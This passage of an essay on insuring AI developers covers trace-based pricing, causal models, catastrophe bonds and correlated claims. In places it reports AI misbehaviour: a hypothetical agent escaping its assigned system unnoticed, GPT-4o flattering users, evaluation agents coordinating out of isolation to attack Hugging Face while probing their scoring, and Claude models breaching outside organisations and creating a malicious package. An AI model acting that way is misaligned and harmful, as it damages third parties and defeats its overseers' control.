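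A falling rate of incidents per use can also hide growth in the worst losses. According to an index by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, reported incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80% over the period, but the number of incidents quadrupled. The worst cases also grew more serious, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. But an insurer that set its prices by this rate alone would have cut them while its largest possible claim was growing.

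### Test results and agent logs

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use tests to make up for scarce loss data. In their formula, the insurer multiplies the likely size of a loss by the chance of failure per use and the amount of use. It then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of many simultaneous claims, and adds a profit margin. The insurer would estimate the chance of failure by simulating ordinary use, and use red-teaming to find out how bad a failure could get.

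An insurer can repeat such a simulation thousands of times to measure the failure rate very precisely, but it still has to guess how often a simulated failure corresponds to a paid claim. It can check the predicted failure rate against the rate among real customers a few months later.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, go further and price individual tasks from a *trace*, the log of every action an agent took. Their method, trace-economic underwriting, has four steps:

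1. A program sorts each action into a class such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment.
2. It scores the action for how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when it came in the task, and how clearly the logs would tie a loss to the agent. It multiplies the result by a score for irreversibility, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.
3. It combines the scores for the whole task, with a weight of 60% on the average action and 40% on the average of the worst fifth.
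4. It converts this into a chance of failure, and then into an expected claim, using what the customer has at stake and the policy's deductible and limit.

In one of their examples, an agent must fix how a company's database handles dates. Eight of its ten actions change nothing. The ninth overwrites live records without a trial run and scores 0.62 out of 1. The whole task scores 0.29, which the formula converts into a 22% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324, which is the expected loss plus 5%, plus 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, plus $50 for administration.

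Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real logs from coding agents. In the simulation, charging every customer of a product the same premium missed the correct price by $17,700 on average, while pricing from traces missed it by $569. On the real logs, they used the scores to decide when a person should step in before a risky action. This reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, and a person had to review 18.8% of tasks. A human expert checked 300 of the program's labels and accepted 295 unchanged.

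The $569 figure is limited evidence that the method prices accurately. No insurer had paid any of these losses, so the "correct price" was an expected loss that the simulation had assigned. The simulation also generated the agents' actions from the same hidden failure rate that determined the loss, so the scores were bound to predict the loss well. On 5,000 real logs, the scores were much worse at separating failed tasks from successful ones, reaching 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method's own rules set the dollar amounts for those logs, and the expert could judge whether the rules were sensible but not whether the amounts were right. Xu and colleagues present the results as a comparison of pricing methods rather than as usable rates. To test the prices properly, an insurer would have to set them for a group of customers in advance and compare them with the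 claims that followed.

The method also prices a customer's use of an agent rather than a developer's release. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of comparable past tasks an insurer needs grows with the number of features that describe a task. They conclude that the method works only for agents with a defined role and limited permissions, not for general-purpose agents. A developer's insurer might still adapt it by giving a model the same thousand tasks before and after safety work and comparing the traces. This would measure the effect of that work directly, but Xu and colleagues did not try it.

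### Scenarios and causal models

A causal model breaks an accident into steps and estimates the chance of each. Suppose an untested agent has a 40% chance of ever trying to leave its assigned system, a 40% chance of doing so unnoticed if it tries, and a 50% chance of then causing a $100m loss. Multiplying these gives an 8% chance of the loss. If testing halves the chance that the agent tries, the chance of the loss falls to 4%. The insurer supplies the steps and their probabilities, and the model produces the chance of a loss and an estimate of what testing is worth.

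This approach suits the discount well because the insurer doesn't have to wait for accidents to study the step that testing changes. It can run tested and untested agents in a closed system and count the attempts. But the errors multiply, so if each of the three estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The model also leaves out any route to an accident that nobody thought of. The Reactor Safety Study, an elaborate model of this kind, was much further from the later record than the insurers' prices were.

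Insurers use similar models for hurricanes and earthquakes, which they can check against a long historical record. For AI, Trout and colleagues are still urging risk-modelling firms and public authorities to write the first formal scenarios. Until enough accidents have happened, an insurer can check a model's individual steps against experiments and near misses, but can't check its final figure.

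### Expert judgement

Where nobody can run the experiment, the insurer has to rely on experts. It could ask each one for a range they consider 90% likely to contain the true effect of testing, and combine the answers into a prior estimate.

The insurer can check the experts on questions that will soon have answers, such as how many of 1,000 standard attacks will succeed against the next model. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the right answer only half the time, the insurer should widen that expert's other ranges too. But someone who predicts the results of standard attacks well may be no better than anyone else at predicting a catastrophe.

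When experts are overconfident, the credibility formula is slow to correct their errors. If they persuade the insurer that their estimate is worth as much as 500 releases of experience rather than 50, ten actual releases get a weight of only 2%. Experts may also have a stake in the estimate. Trout notes that virtually all the relevant knowledge is inside the AI industry, whose companies would pay the premiums. Governments could supply some independent evidence. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores that no private evaluator could produce, taken from classified tests of, for example, a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

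### Catastrophe bonds

An insurer can also find out how likely investors think a disaster is by selling a *catastrophe bond*. Investors pay in, say, $100m, which a trustee holds. If a defined disaster happens within the year, the insurer uses the money to pay claims. Otherwise the investors get it back. Either way, they receive a *coupon*, a payment for taking the risk. Investors who wanted only enough to cover their expected loss would accept a coupon 4 percentage points above ordinary interest for a 4% chance of losing their money, and 8 points above for an 8% chance.

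The bond could tie its coupon to safety. If the coupon fell by about 3.3 percentage points when the developer passed the outside check described earlier, the developer would get the same $3.3m discount, which would make the $2m test worthwhile. If two bonds differed only in whether the developer had tested, the difference in their coupons would be investors' estimate of what testing achieves.

No such pair of bonds exists, and the prices would be hard to interpret if it did. A 12% coupon might mean that investors see a 12% chance of disaster, or that they see a 4% chance and want three times the average loss as compensation. Telling which would require comparing many coupons with many years of payouts, and the sample-size problem would return. Trout and colleagues add that investors know far less than the developer does, so someone must still pay for a proper assessment before the bond is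 issued. Catastrophe bonds are also expensive, because investors must put up the whole amount in advance, and they provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

### A new price for each release

A new model can make the insurer's estimate wrong, however the insurer arrived at it. Suppose a developer buys a one-year policy in January, at the price for a tested model, and replaces the model in April. Testing the April model would not change the premium the developer has already paid, so the discount gives it no reason to test again until renewal. If the insurer instead charges an $8m premium for each release and refunds $4m once it has verified the test, the developer has the same reason to test in April as in January.

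The policy then has to define a release. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many people found that the model flattered users and could reinforce their delusions. A contract that set a new price only for a newly named model would have left the price unchanged after this update, and the quarterly tests that some AI safety standards require might have missed it too. Quarterly tests are still much better than annual ones, because at the current rate of progress, the length of the tasks that agents can complete grows by about two-thirds in three months and eightfold in a year.

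An insurer can require the developer to report changes of this kind, which might include further training, access to new tools, weaker safeguards and a large increase in users. But if reporting a change would raise the premium by $4m, the developer saves $4m by calling it a minor update. Outsiders can easily see a public launch, so if the insurer would discover 80% of unreported launches, a $5m penalty is enough to offset that saving. A loosened internal safeguard is much harder to spot, and if the insurer would discover only 10% of those, the penalty has to be $40m.

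The insurer can improve its chances of detecting a change to the model by asking the public version the same questions every day and comparing the answers. This costs little and doesn't require the developer's help, but the insurer would not detect changes to models the developer uses only internally.

With frequent repricing, the developer can no longer count on affordable cover for its next model. If that model turns out to be dangerous, the premium will rise just when the developer most wants insurance. The insurer could limit this increase by agreeing to a maximum premium in advance, but it would then undercharge for the most dangerous models.

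### When a test causes the loss

The worked example assumes that accidents happen after release, but several happened during tests in the summer of 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that July were taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. To METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

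Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the breaches dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

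An insurer that starts counting at release would leave these events out when it sets the premium. A premium per release also makes no sense for an internal model that the developer may never release. The hours that agents run, both inside and outside the company, would be a better measure of exposure. When estimating how often evaluations go wrong, the insurer should count the attack by 700 agents as one event, because the agents were communicating and so were not independent observations.

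They also change the value of testing. Suppose the thorough test in the worked example has a 1% chance of causing a $100m accident. It still cuts the chance of an accident after release from 8% to 4%, but the overall reduction is only three percentage points, and the incentive gap rises from $50m to about $67m. If the test had more than a 2% chance of causing such an accident, it would not be worth running.

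A policy that begins at release makes this worse. The developer would pay $2m for the test and bear the whole risk of an accident during it, which averages $1m. It would therefore need a discount of at least $3m to run the test, but only $2m if the policy also covered test accidents. Covering them creates another moral hazard, because the developer has less reason to keep the test isolated. If better isolation costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a test accident from 1% to 0.1%, the developer will pay for it only if it must bear at least the first $22m of any test accident. An insurer could therefore cover testing with a $22m deductible, which adds very little to the developer's average cost for a properly isolated test.

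### One flaw and many claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because an insurer with many policies can then predict its total claims. Suppose it sells $1m policies to 1,000 businesses that use AI, and each has a 4% chance of a total loss. Expected claims are $40,000 per policy, and in a typical year actual claims per policy are within about $6,000 of that.

Now suppose all 1,000 use the same model, and that each year there is a 2% chance that a flaw in it causes half of them to claim. Xu and colleagues give a formula for this. If *q* is the chance of a shared failure, and *S* and *I* are the average claims per policy in a year with one and a year without, then the variance of the average claim approaches

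*q*(1 − *q*)(*S* − *I*)²

as the number of policies grows. Here *S* is $500,000 and *I* is $40,000, so the standard deviation never falls below about $64,000 per policy, however many policies the insurer sells. In a year with the flaw, it would pay $500m out of fair premiums of about $49m.

Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. The risk of one flaw causing losses at many businesses is limited because each company sells several families of models that fail in different ways, developers fix flaws quickly, and most application makers keep another company's model as a backup. But losses can also occur together when the models have nothing in common. An appeal court ruling could expand the liability of every AI developer at once, and unexpected changes in the law helped bring parts of the US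 liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, use six criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk, which they condense from a list that Berliner published in 1982. A frontier developer's liability meets some of them better than others:

| Criterion | A frontier developer's liability |
|---|---|
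| Losses happen by chance | Mostly, though the developer decides what to release and when |
| The insurer can estimate their probability and size | Poorly, for the reasons above |
| Losses are independent | Not when one flaw or one court ruling affects many policies |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Only because the policy sets one |
| Buyer and insurer can agree on a premium | For small limits so far |
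| No intentional acts or severe moral hazard | Depends on what the developer keeps at stake and what the insurer can check |

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements rather than the policies. They conclude that dependence on a few models is the only truly new obstacle. They cite a broker's view that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one customer, but can't readily price a model provider's mistake that affects many customers at once.

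Insurers of businesses that use AI currently deal with scarce loss data and changing models by setting low limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. The exclusion is hard to apply because a claims adjuster has to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in what the customer built around it. The adjuster might test this by running the same instructions on the bare model, but only if the customer kept detailed logs.

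An insurer that covers the developer cannot exclude failures of the model, because they are what the developer wants to insure, but it can treat all claims from one flaw as a single loss. If a flaw costs 1,000 businesses $1m each, a $100m policy with such a clause pays $100m in total and the developer pays the other $900m. A developer that can pay such a sum therefore has a strong reason to look for flaws that could affect many customers.
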